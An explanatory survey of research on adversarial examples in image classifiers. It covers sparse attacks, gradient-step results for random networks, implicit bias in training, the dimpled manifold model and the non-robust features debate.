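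Such figures can overstate robustness when the attacks used to measure it are weak. Two networks trained against an earlier sparse attack kept 56% and 61% accuracy under that attack, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under the combination of attacks Zhong and Liu used. Zhong and Liu's own two networks have held up better. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces a stronger single attack and tests it on 2,000 images. Under this attack combined with the older ones, Zhong and Liu's networks keep 31.9% and 56.3% accuracy at 20 pixels, while an ordinary network falls to 0.1% at 10 pixels.

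These networks show that adversarial training can protect many real images against sparse attacks, even when the attacker can change several times m + 1 coordinates. This is consistent with the mathematical argument, which assumes that pixels can take any value. Training can reduce the influence of each pixel so that an attacker limited to the valid range has to change more pixels, but one extreme value outside that range could still have a large effect.

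The new attack takes up to 10,000 gradient steps to choose its 20 pixels, because the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of large pixel changes. A sparse attack can move a pixel across its whole brightness range, and the gradient may change substantially over that distance. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the two trained with Sparse-PGD, the change predicted from the gradient had a slightly negative correlation with the actual change. The attack therefore uses the gradient only to propose pixels and colours, and keeps a proposal only if it lowers the loss that the attack minimises. Without this check, accuracy under attack on the more robust of the two Sparse-PGD networks was 87.2% instead of 58.0%.

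Training against sparse attacks is difficult for a similar reason. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) points out that two permitted sparse perturbations can be much farther apart than two permitted L2 or L∞ ones. The worst-case loss can therefore change more abruptly as the network's weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

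## One gradient step in networks with random weights

Shamir and colleagues put no limit on how far each coordinate may move, and they left the L2 case open. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore looked for short L2 perturbations. They studied networks with random weights, as before training. In this section, a "step" is a gradient step on the input, and a "training step" is one that changes the weights.

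Their theorem applies to any nonzero input x and a random ReLU network with a single output, whose sign is the label. Each layer must be much narrower than the one before. Then, with probability approaching 1 as d grows, following the gradient for a length of about ‖x‖/√d (times a logarithmic factor) flips the sign. The result does not depend on how the inputs are distributed, unlike the theorems about concentration of measure, so it holds even for problems that some other classifier could solve robustly.

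In the proof, an input of length √d has a score of at most about √(ln d), and the gradient has at least a constant length everywhere near the input. A path not much longer than √(ln d) therefore brings the score to zero. The shrinking layers keep the gradient from vanishing, because when a layer is much wider than the next, its active units can still push the next layer's signals in every direction. The guarantee holds for infinitely small steps, or for finite steps that are small enough, so it does not give a number of steps.

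### Two layers and a single step

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, reduced the number to one. Their network has one hidden layer of N units:

f(x) = (1/√N) · [ a₁ψ(w₁·x) + a₂ψ(w₂·x) + … + a_N ψ(w_N·x) ]

Here ψ is the activation function and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random. Each wⱼ has d independent normal entries with variance 1/d, so its length is close to 1. The input has length √d, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1.

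Each wⱼ·x is then a normal number with variance 1. The score adds up N terms of about that size with random signs. Such a sum is typically about √N, and the factor 1/√N brings the score to about 1. The gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/√N) · [ a₁ψ′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + a_N ψ′(w_N·x)w_N ]

The gradient is also a sum of N terms of about length 1 with random signs, so its length is about 1. If the score is close to linear, the distance to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, or about 1, whatever the input dimension. The input has length √d, so the change needed is a smaller fraction of the input as d grows.

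We can be more exact for ReLU units, because the score equals ∇f(x)·x and the gradient points in a uniformly random direction. The estimated distance is then the absolute value of x's component in a random direction. For large d, that component is close to a standard normal variable, so the distance is below 1 for 68% of random networks and below 2 for 95%. With d = 10,000 the input has length 100, so a change of 2% of that length should be enough to cross the boundary in 95% of networks.

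### How much the gradient changes along the step

This estimate is useful only if the gradient stays nearly the same along the step. Suppose f(x) is positive, and write g for the gradient at x. After a step of length s against the gradient, the score is at most

f(x) − s(‖g‖ − Δ)

where Δ is the largest change in the gradient anywhere within distance s of x. One step is enough if Δ is well below ‖g‖ and s is long enough.

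For a smooth activation function, the second derivatives of f limit Δ. In a direction u chosen in advance, with length 1, the second derivative is

(1/√N) · [ a₁(w₁·u)²ψ″(w₁·x) + … + a_N (w_N·u)²ψ″(w_N·x) ]

For a direction u fixed in advance, each (wⱼ·u)² is about 1/d and the random signs mostly cancel, so the whole expression is about 1/d. But the attacker follows the gradient, which depends on the same random weights. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the expression for all directions at once by checking a fine grid of them. The number of grid points is exponential in d, and allowing for the worst one raises the bound from about 1/d to about 1/√d. Δ is therefore at most about s/√d, ignoring constants and logarithms.

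For example, if d = 10,000, f(x) = 0.7, the gradient has length 0.7 and the step has length 2, then Δ is about 2/100 = 0.02. The score after the step is at most 0.7 − 2 × 0.68 = −0.66, so its sign has flipped. Even if the omitted constants made Δ ten times larger, the score would be at most −0.3.

The constants in the proof are much worse than that. For a success probability of 99%, the published proof by Bubeck and colleagues allows for a step of length 137 or more, while an input with 10,000 coordinates has length 100. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful for inputs of this size. It establishes how the step length scales with d, but we need experiments to find the actual lengths.

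ReLU units have no second derivative, and their gradient jumps when they switch on or off. A unit switches if the step changes the sign of wⱼ·x. A step of length s that is perpendicular to x and chosen in advance switches about s/(π√d) of the units. With d = 10,000 and s = 2, that is 0.6% of them. The gradient then changes by a vector of length about √0.006, or 0.08, which is small compared with the gradient's length of about 0.7.

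In both cases the network is nearly linear over distances much shorter than √d, even if its behaviour over longer distances is complicated. Bubeck and colleagues present this as theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave in 2014. For ReLU networks, they add that the attacker can also step along a₁w₁ + … + a_N w_N, which is the same direction for every input, so the gradient at x is not needed. An input activates about half of the units, so the cosine between this direction and the input's own gradient is about 0.7, and the step has to be only about 1.4 times as long.

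Their experiments used 100 random networks of each size and 100 random inputs per network. For each input, they looked for the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that flipped the sign of the network's output. With one hidden layer, they found such a multiple for every input once d and N were both above 50. This success rate is weak evidence when d is near 50, because with a gradient of length 0.7 the search allows steps of length 14, twice the length of an input with 50 coordinates. The stronger evidence is the smallest successful multiple, which stayed about the same as d grew, even though the inputs became longer. The same held for random networks with up to six hidden layers, although these had to be larger before the sign flipped for every input.

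### Other widths, depths and activation functions

Bubeck and colleagues' proof requires N to grow more slowly than exponentially in d, because the grid argument fails for wider networks. This left open whether extremely wide networks are more robust. Montanari and Wu (2022) proved that they are not in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their result also covers non-smooth activation functions, as long as the slope is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

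Montanari and Wu avoid the grid by checking only the direction that the attacker uses. The gradient at x depends on the N numbers wⱼ·x, where the wⱼ are the first-layer weight vectors. The parts of these vectors perpendicular to x are random and independent of those numbers, so the gradient is a random vector perpendicular to x, with length about 1, plus a part along x with length only about 1/√d. They extend this calculation to the score after the step. They let the step length grow with d, however slowly, so that the probability of success approaches 1. The step has to grow because a fixed length of 2 would fail for about 5% of random ReLU networks at any large d.

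The length of the network's input matters for some activation functions. For example, if each unit stays off until its own input exceeds 1, a network input much shorter than √d leaves nearly every unit off, and small changes to it have no effect. Units without such a threshold, like ReLU units with no bias, behave the same way at every scale.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the single-step result to networks of any fixed depth, without requiring the layers to get narrower. The step length is still proportional to ‖x‖/√d, but the constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

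Narrow layers limit how far this near-linearity extends. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates and length 100, and an early layer has only 100 units. The signal in that layer has length about 10. A step of length 1 is 1% of the input's length but can change the narrow layer's signal by up to about 10%, and a larger relative change switches more of the later units on or off. Bartlett and colleagues therefore require the narrowest layer's width to exceed a power of the logarithm of the greatest width. In their proof, that power is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Even with one hidden layer and a greatest width of 10,000, the required width is about 10²³¹, so the proof does not cover any network that anyone could build.

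They also proved that the result fails for extremely deep networks. Each random ReLU layer makes any two signals more alike. For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine of the angle between their signals is about 0.32 after one wide layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and keeps rising towards 1. After enough layers, all inputs of the same length produce nearly the same output, so they all get the same label and there is no boundary to cross. The theorem requires at least d³ layers, about 480 million for an MNIST digit, and even wider layers. What happens between a fixed depth and d³ layers is unknown.

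Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too, with almost no restriction on the layers after the first. But the proof doesn't give a way to find them, and the distances it gives are longer than necessary.

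In 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single step of length about ‖x‖/√d is sufficient for such networks. No attack can do better in general, because a random linear classifier already requires a change of about this size. Their proof also bounds the score, the gradient and the change in the gradient. To bound how much a convolutional layer can stretch a signal, they split the signal into frequencies, which the layer processes separately. The result requires a fixed depth, layers that don't widen too much and smooth activation functions, though they conjecture that it also holds for ReLU networks.

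### Comparing random and trained networks

Training changes the weights, so these theorems do not apply to a trained classifier. Trained networks could still have boundaries at similar distances, though. For a random ReLU network with two classes, the average distance to the boundary should be about 0.8‖x‖/√d, because the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.8. The table compares this with the average L2 perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with DeepFool in 2015, as fractions of the image's L2 norm.

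| Data | Predicted for random weights | Measured on trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.028 | 0.11–0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.014 | 0.023–0.030 |
| ImageNet | 0.0021 | 0.0019–0.0027 |

The prediction is close to the measured size for ImageNet, about half of it for CIFAR-10, and 4 to 7 times too small for MNIST. Some of the agreement may be luck, since the trained networks had up to 1,000 classes and training changes both the scores and the gradients. Still, a trained network's boundary is about as near to photographs as a random network's, and clearly farther from digits.

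Daniely and Schacham's own small experiment in 2020 gave a similar result for digits. They trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, and rescaled each digit to length 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was 1. They then ran gradient descent on 1,000 digits, and most of the adversarial examples it found were a few units from the original digit.

In 2018, experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also showed that gradients still grow as √d after ordinary training. But nobody has proved that trained networks stay as close to linear as those with random weights, which Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question. One-step attacks often fail after adversarial training, so networks cannot stay nearly linear under every kind of training.

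### Why training can prefer a nearby boundary

Another line of theory starts from the end of training instead of the beginning. A common loss function is the logistic loss, which never reaches zero. Even after the network labels every training example correctly, training continues to lower the loss by making the weights larger. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe the direction in which the weights then grow. For ReLU networks trained with infinitely small steps, it approaches a solution of this problem:

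minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ stands for all the weights and yᵢ is +1 or −1. (The solution only has to satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum, so it may not be the best one.) This tendency is called the implicit bias of training, because nobody asked for small weights.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights give the largest boundary distance. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that this is no longer true with a hidden layer. In their simplest example there are d training inputs, each zero except for one coordinate equal to √d, and half of them have each label. Two networks with one hidden unit per training input both give outputs of exactly +1 or −1 on these inputs:

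- In the robust network, unit j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. Each input activates only its own unit, and the others stay off until a change reaches an L2 size of √d/2.
- In the other network, unit j has weights xⱼ/d and no bias. Each input activates its own unit, and all the others are exactly at the point of switching on.

The second network is better by the criterion above because its weights are smaller, but an attacker can switch on all the units with the opposite label at once. Raising each of their d/2 coordinates by 4/√d adds 4/d to the output of each unit, or 2 in total, and moves the network's output from 1 to −1. The L2 size of this change is 2√2, or about 2.8, for every d. With d = 10,000, no change with an L2 size below 50 can flip the label in the robust network.

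The example also shows that one gradient step can fail to cross the decision boundary even when the boundary is close. Most software treats the slope of a ReLU unit at exactly zero as zero, so the gradient at a training input includes only that input's own unit. Moving along this gradient lowers the output to 0 after a length of 100 and never makes it negative. A tiny random change to the input turns on about half of the other units, and a single gradient step of length about 3 then flips the output's sign.

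Vardi and colleagues' general theorem covers n nearly perpendicular training inputs of length √d, with a fixed share of each label. If no dot product between two inputs exceeds d/2, there is a network in which any training input must change by more than √d/8 before its predicted label flips. However, if the dot products and n are small enough, every network that training can converge to is vulnerable to a change of length on the order of √(d/n). This change points along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and the same change works for every training input and every network width. If the inputs are almost perpendicular and n grows in proportion to d (the theorem allows at most about d/3 inputs), the length of the change does not grow with d.

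For random inputs, the limit on n grows only about as fast as √d. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues went well beyond this limit, to n = d^1.5, or about 32,000 inputs. At least 92% of the inputs had close to the smallest margin, and one change much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of those. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them, and training continued far longer than usual, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰.

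In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for new inputs, on data with a learnable pattern. The inputs form q clusters, each with one label, and the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Training produces a two-layer ReLU network that labels nearly all new inputs correctly, but a change of length on the order of √(d/q) flips nearly all of those labels. A robust network exists for this problem too, and fooling it takes a change longer than √d/8.

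The robust network has one unit per cluster, so its output for an input is sensitive only to changes along that input's cluster direction. The trained network is sensitive to all q cluster directions, much like a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label. Small changes along each of these directions therefore add up. The adversarial direction depends only on the clusters, which would explain why the same perturbation can fool different networks.

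This theorem also guarantees a gap only when the dimension d and the number of clusters q are very large. Even with d = 10,000, exactly perpendicular centres and a spread of 0.01 per coordinate, its conditions allow at most 26 clusters. The bound on the adversarial change is then an unknown constant times √(d/q) ≈ 20, while the robust network is guaranteed to resist changes up to 12.5. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) reached a similar conclusion for data confined to a linear subspace, where the large gradients point out of the subspace.

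### Recent results on training

How much harm implicit bias does depends on the network and the training. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, describe a proof by Min and Vidal that training on clustered data finds robust two-layer networks if the units use polynomial versions of ReLU. Changing the loss can also help. For linear classifiers, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that adversarial training against L∞ perturbations leads gradient descent towards the weights with the largest margin under attack.

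Even when training leads to a robust network, it may take too long. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with two ReLU units and a single input coordinate, trained on one example of each class, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both examples. They proved that under gradient descent the boundary converges to 0, but that for almost all starting weights its distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps.

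The boundary converges slowly because its position is a ratio. The numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows with the weights, which increase only as ln t after t training steps. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. In experiments with common ways of choosing the starting weights, convergence was often even slower.

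Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, but they have not proved this. In their example, which has one input coordinate, a boundary that is 0.1 from its best position is still 0.9 from the nearest training example, so slow convergence alone does not produce the tiny boundary distances of image classifiers.

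## The dimpled manifold model: a boundary that stays close to all the data

The theorems about implicit bias describe networks at the end of training. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, which Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel published in 2021 and revised in 2022, describes how the decision boundary moves during training. On their account, training first brings the boundary close to the entire data manifold, the surface that contains all the images, and then bends it slightly so that it passes on the correct side of each training example. The boundary therefore ends up near every image. In this section, a "step" is a gradient step on the input, and distances are L2 unless another norm is given.

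### Clinging, then dimpling

In the model's illustration, the possible inputs fill a cube and the data lie on a horizontal sheet at mid-height. Red and blue clusters alternate on the sheet like the squares of a chessboard. In a simulation, the trained network's boundary was nearly horizontal, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls between them that one might expect.

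Suppose the untrained boundary passes high above part of the sheet, and the network labels everything below it blue. The blue clusters there are already classified correctly, so training hardly moves the boundary near them, but each red cluster pulls it down. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the blue clusters pull it up. Almost every correction therefore moves the boundary towards the sheet. This clinging phase is usually fast. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow dimples under the red clusters and over the blue ones.

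The depth of the dimples depends on how steeply the score changes perpendicular to the sheet. Let u be a position on the sheet and z the height above it, and suppose the score is

f(u, z) = s · (z + h(u))

with positive values for red. The boundary is then at height −h(u), and s is the off-manifold slope. To give a red example a score of c, the boundary must pass c/s below it. With c = 5, that is 0.5 for a slope of 10 and 0.005 for a slope of 1,000. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel argue that networks develop steep off-manifold slopes because shallow dimples need only gentle bends. A gentle dimple can also cover the gaps between training examples, which would help with new images.

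This argument is incomplete because the training loss depends only on scores on the sheet, where f(u, 0) = s · h(u). Those scores run from c at a red cluster to −c at the next blue one, whatever the slope. A steep slope with shallow dimples therefore has the same training loss as a gentle slope with deep ones, so any preference between them must come from the way gradient descent changes the weights. The paper doesn't derive such a preference and supports it only by analogy with hammering sheet metal.

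### A short move to the boundary and an equal one past it

An image at height 0 with score c reaches the boundary after moving a distance c/s off the manifold, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel call ε. After a move of 2ε the score is −c, so the network is as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one. With two classes and c = 5, the probability of the correct label falls from 99.3% at the start to 50% at ε and 0.7% at 2ε. This symmetry holds only if the slope stays constant over the whole move. The number of gradient steps to the boundary is about ε divided by the step length.

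The model may also explain why a perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole is not green. Photographs of guacamole are far from the cat along the manifold, and the shortest path to the guacamole label leads off the manifold, to images that no camera would record. A perturbation of length 1 in a random perpendicular direction changes each of the d coordinates by about 1/√d, which looks like faint noise. The choice of norm also affects this appearance, as an appendix to the paper explains. L∞ attacks change every pixel by the same amount, including the background, while L2 perturbations concentrate around the object's outline.

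### The boundary during training

The simulations used a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units. The data lay on a line in a square or on a flat sheet in a cube. In both cases the boundary came very close to the data within the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and the dimples formed over the rest of the 200 epochs.

The network's output weights were fixed random numbers with magnitudes up to 1. By default, the PyTorch library would initialize such a layer with weights of magnitude below 1/√4000, or about 0.016. Training adjusts the scores on the sheet, but a large initial slope off the sheet can persist, so the large output weights may have brought the boundary unusually close to the data. These weights are not the whole cause, however. In 2023, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi trained a network with PyTorch's default initial weights on seven points along a line, and its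 boundary also passed close to the data.

Nobody can plot a boundary in 3,072 dimensions, so for CIFAR-10 Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet50, a 50-layer image network. The distance fell quickly during the first few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases, although the distance was already small before training, as expected from the theorems about random weights. The measurements provide little evidence about the boundary's shape, because a boundary that follows the whole manifold would produce the same curve as one that comes near it only at the images.

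Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had already described a classification problem in which the boundary moves close to the data late in training. The inputs are CIFAR-sized images that are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of them have wrong labels. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can withstand L∞ changes of 0.9. An 18-layer network was robust after one epoch, but by the end of training a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image, because the boundary had bent to fit the mislabelled images. The dimpled manifold model does not strictly apply, because the pixel noise spreads the data across all the input dimensions, but the example shows that a boundary can end up close to the data without a clinging phase.

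### On- and off-manifold attacks with an estimated manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel used autoencoders to separate on-manifold from off-manifold directions in real images. An autoencoder compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it from them. Slightly changing each of the k numbers alters the reconstruction in k directions, which they took as the directions of the manifold at the original image. They then ran PGD without constraints, with every gradient projected onto those k directions, and with every gradient projected onto the directions perpendicular to them. Each attack stopped as soon as the label changed. Their own copy of the paper, *The dimpled Manifold Model*, gives the average distances in full. The last row of the table can be calculated from d and k alone.

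| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Estimated manifold dimension k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Distance, unconstrained attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Distance, on-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Distance, off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Total length of perturbation ÷ its on-manifold length | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio for a random direction, √(d/k) | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |

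On-manifold attacks had to go 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as unconstrained ones, while off-manifold attacks went only 1.01 to 1.03 times as far. A gradient pointing in a random direction would give nearly the same result, so these distances are not strong support for the model. If the score is close to linear over these distances, an attack confined to the manifold must travel ‖g‖/‖g_on‖ times as far as an unconstrained one, where g is the gradient and g_on its on-manifold part. The sixth row reports the same ratio, so the attack distances and the perpendicularity test measure almost the same thing. With a random gradient direction, the ratios would be 4.9 to 7 for on-manifold attacks and 1.01 to 1.02 for off-manifold attacks.

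The perturbations are more perpendicular to the manifold than chance would make them only on CIFAR-10, and the excess is small. On MNIST they are much less perpendicular. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel suggest this is because a linear classifier can already handle MNIST. They also found that the on-manifold part of each perturbation accounted for 8% of the change in the scores on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. For a random gradient, the share would be k/d, which is 2%, 4% and 2% respectively.

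The attack distances on CIFAR-10 are also imprecise. The stated step length was 0.12 for the unconstrained attack and 1.2 for the on-manifold attack. An attack that stops only at the end of a step can overshoot the boundary by almost a full step, which may inflate the on-manifold average of 1.87. If the paths are straight, an average unconstrained attack takes about 3 steps of 0.12 on CIFAR-10, 15 steps of 0.01 on ImageNet and 51 steps of 0.02 on MNIST. These counts depend on step length as well as distance, so the boundary takes about five times as many steps to reach on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, even though it is about half as far away.

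The measurements therefore support the modest claim that most of an adversarial perturbation lies off the manifold, because most directions do. They do not show that training creates a preference for off-manifold directions. The 2021 abstract presented perpendicularity as the claim that the experiments strongly supported. The 2022 revision leads with the two phases instead and puts the perpendicularity figures in an appendix. Yannic Kilcher, who explains research papers on YouTube, rejected the model in a 2021 video about *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* and also presented a "stretchy feature model".

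### How good the estimated manifold is

The average distance between an image and its autoencoder reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet, or about 2, 26 and 260 times the distance to the decision boundary. The "manifold directions" at an image therefore typically come from a point farther away than the boundary. The paper also reports mean squared errors of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0001, which do not match these distances. If they are averages per coordinate, the distances would be only 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. Even then, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet reconstructions would be farther from the originals than the boundary is.

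The right value of k is also uncertain. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied three standard estimators and got 13 to 38 for MNIST and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches they got 12 to 31, about a hundredth of the 3,584 used for sharks and goldfish. With k = 30, a random direction in ImageNet's input space would have a ratio of about 71 instead of 6.48. Linear methods give larger values. Melamed and colleagues needed 86 principal components for MNIST and 98 for CIFAR-10 to capture 90% of the variance. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) points out that such methods can count off-manifold directions as on-manifold ones when the manifold is curved. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) models the manifold without autoencoders and uses it to construct on-manifold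 adversarial examples.

The estimated directions do capture real structure in the images, because on-manifold perturbations of digits and small pictures made visual sense. To turn an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part of a perturbation darkened the strokes that close the two loops. To turn a plane into a ship, it colored the grass blue. The off-manifold parts were hard to interpret. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold perturbations were mostly too small to see.

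### Attacks on a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele compared on- and off-manifold attacks in 2019. They used image generators to approximate the manifold, and also experimented with synthetic images whose generator they knew. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. On-manifold adversarial examples also exist, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) recounts that Stutz, Hein and Schiele regarded these as generalisation errors, the kind a classifier makes on new images anyway. If so, more accurate classifiers should have fewer of them.

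*When adversarial examples are excusable* took this further in 2022 with 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves. A network trained on 66 million drawings classified whether a curve crosses itself with 98.75% accuracy. Pixel changes with an L2 size of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks on the generator's settings, which never leave the manifold, reduced accuracy only to 94.8% at the most damaging of nine sizes. Larger attacks of this kind did less damage, although many changed the curve enough to change its true label.

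This is better evidence than the autoencoder distances, because errors on the manifold were scarce at every distance in these drawings. If they were only a few times farther away, a larger on-manifold attack would reach them.

The same experiments also tested training with random pixel noise as a defense. The noise makes the manifold thicker in all directions, and training with it raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%. The dimpled manifold model predicts an improvement, since random noise is almost entirely off-manifold and training on it should deepen the dimples. Adversarial training should deepen them too, by about 2ε.

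### A network trained only on mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reported a result that has become a test for theories of adversarial examples. The experiment has three stages:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10.
2. Perturb every training image until this network gives it a chosen wrong label, and store the image with that label. A perturbed cat still looks like a cat but now carries the label "dog".
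3. Train a second network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

In one version, each class's target was the next class on the list, and the L2 limit was 0.5. The second network had never seen a cat-like image labeled "cat", yet it classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with "non-robust features". Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, restates their definitions. A feature is a function φ of the image with mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, it is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is high. It is robustly useful if the average stays high when an attacker may first change x by any δ within the size limit:

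average of [ min over allowed δ of y · φ(x + δ) ]

For example, suppose every cat photograph contained a faint pattern with an amplitude of 0.01 per pixel, and every dog photograph contained its negative. The pattern would identify the animal perfectly, but an attacker who could change each pixel by 0.02 could reverse it. On this reading, the perturbations insert faint patterns of the target class, and the second network learns them. It can then classify ordinary images because they contain the same patterns with the right labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* argues that if the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, a classifier trained on them would not generalise to ordinary images.

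The dimpled manifold explanation uses only the positions of the images and the boundary. Take two classes, cats and guacamole, with ordinary photographs at height 0 and the cat side above the boundary. The first network's boundary is at −ε near cats and +ε near guacamole. The attack moves each cat image to −2ε, where it gets the label "guacamole", and each guacamole image to +2ε, where it gets the label "cat". The second network's boundary stays close to these shifted images, then bends by ε to pass above the shifted cats and below the shifted guacamole. This puts it at −ε near cats and +ε near guacamole, where the first boundary was. An ordinary cat at height 0 is above it and gets the right label.

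The weakness of this reading is that a flat boundary at height 0 would also separate the shifted images. It would be 2ε from each of them and would need no dimples, but ordinary photographs would lie on it and be labeled at random. The explanation works only if the second boundary follows the shifted surface even though a simpler boundary would also separate the images.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

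Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel describe the readings as complementary and associate the off-manifold dimensions with non-robust features. That association cannot be strictly right, because a coordinate that has the same value in every natural image cannot help to predict the label. Either a useful feature must vary along the manifold, or natural images must stray slightly from it.

An experimenter could test which explanation is correct by removing the components of ordinary images that lie along the directions of the perturbations. The second network's accuracy should fall towards chance if it relies on faint patterns, but should hardly change if the dimple reading is correct, because ordinary images are already at height 0.

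In 2019, Nakkiran changed PGD so that each step also made ten other networks more confident in the correct label. These perturbations still fooled the network they were made for at least 98.6% of the time, but they almost never transferred to a new network. Nakkiran then repeated the three-stage experiment with perturbations from both the original and the modified PGD, using the next class as the target.

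| Perturbations | Transfer to a new network | Second network gives the true label | Second network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ordinary PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, modified | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary PGD | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, modified | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the modified perturbations, the second network learned to assign images that look like cats to the next class. This is a problem for the dimple reading, because those perturbations also crossed the first network's boundary, so the second network should have learned from them where that boundary was. A supporter could reply that each modified perturbation may point off the manifold in its own direction, which would leave the second network no consistent shift to learn. Supporters would then have to explain why ordinary perturbations do share directions.

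Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, and they took the result as further evidence that transfer depends on features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes feature-based examples from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel list transfer between networks as the main open problem for their model. They hope that the shape of the manifold, which is the same for every network, will help to explain it. A shared manifold is not enough by itself, because it leaves many possible adversarial directions. With k = 128, CIFAR-10 has 2,944 independent off-manifold directions, and the cosine between two random ones is typically about 0.02, so something else would have to make two networks' adversarial directions similar.

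### Networks trained on a flat subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved part of this model for the simplest manifold, a flat k-dimensional subspace through the origin. They trained only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network with N hidden units. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a linear combination of the training inputs, which all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes.

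With the usual initial variance of 1/d, this frozen part has a length of about √((d − k)/d) for each unit. Adding up the active units with their random signs gives an off-manifold gradient of about

√( share of active units × (d − k)/d )

For d = 784, k = 28 and half of the units active, that is 0.69. The theorem guarantees at least 0.49 with high probability. A second theorem gives one off-manifold direction that flips the label of every input in the subspace, with a change no longer than

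8√2 · |f(x)| · (1/p) · √(d/(d − k))

where p is the share of units that are active at x and push towards the other label.

The codimension d − k affects only the last factor. For d = 784, this factor is 1.02 when k = 28, 1.41 when k = 392 and 3.1 when k = 700. Once the data fill less than half of the dimensions, more unused dimensions can reduce the bound by at most about 30%. The perturbation is still small relative to the image, whose length typically grows as √d. The second theorem also requires a codimension of at least 32(N − 1) ln(N²d), which limits the network to 3 hidden units for an MNIST-sized input and about 200 for an ImageNet-sized one.

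Unlike in clinging, the steep off-manifold slope in this mechanism is present before training, and training does not remove it. The attack direction also comes from the random initial weights, so networks with different initial weights would have nearly perpendicular attack directions, and perturbations would not transfer between them.

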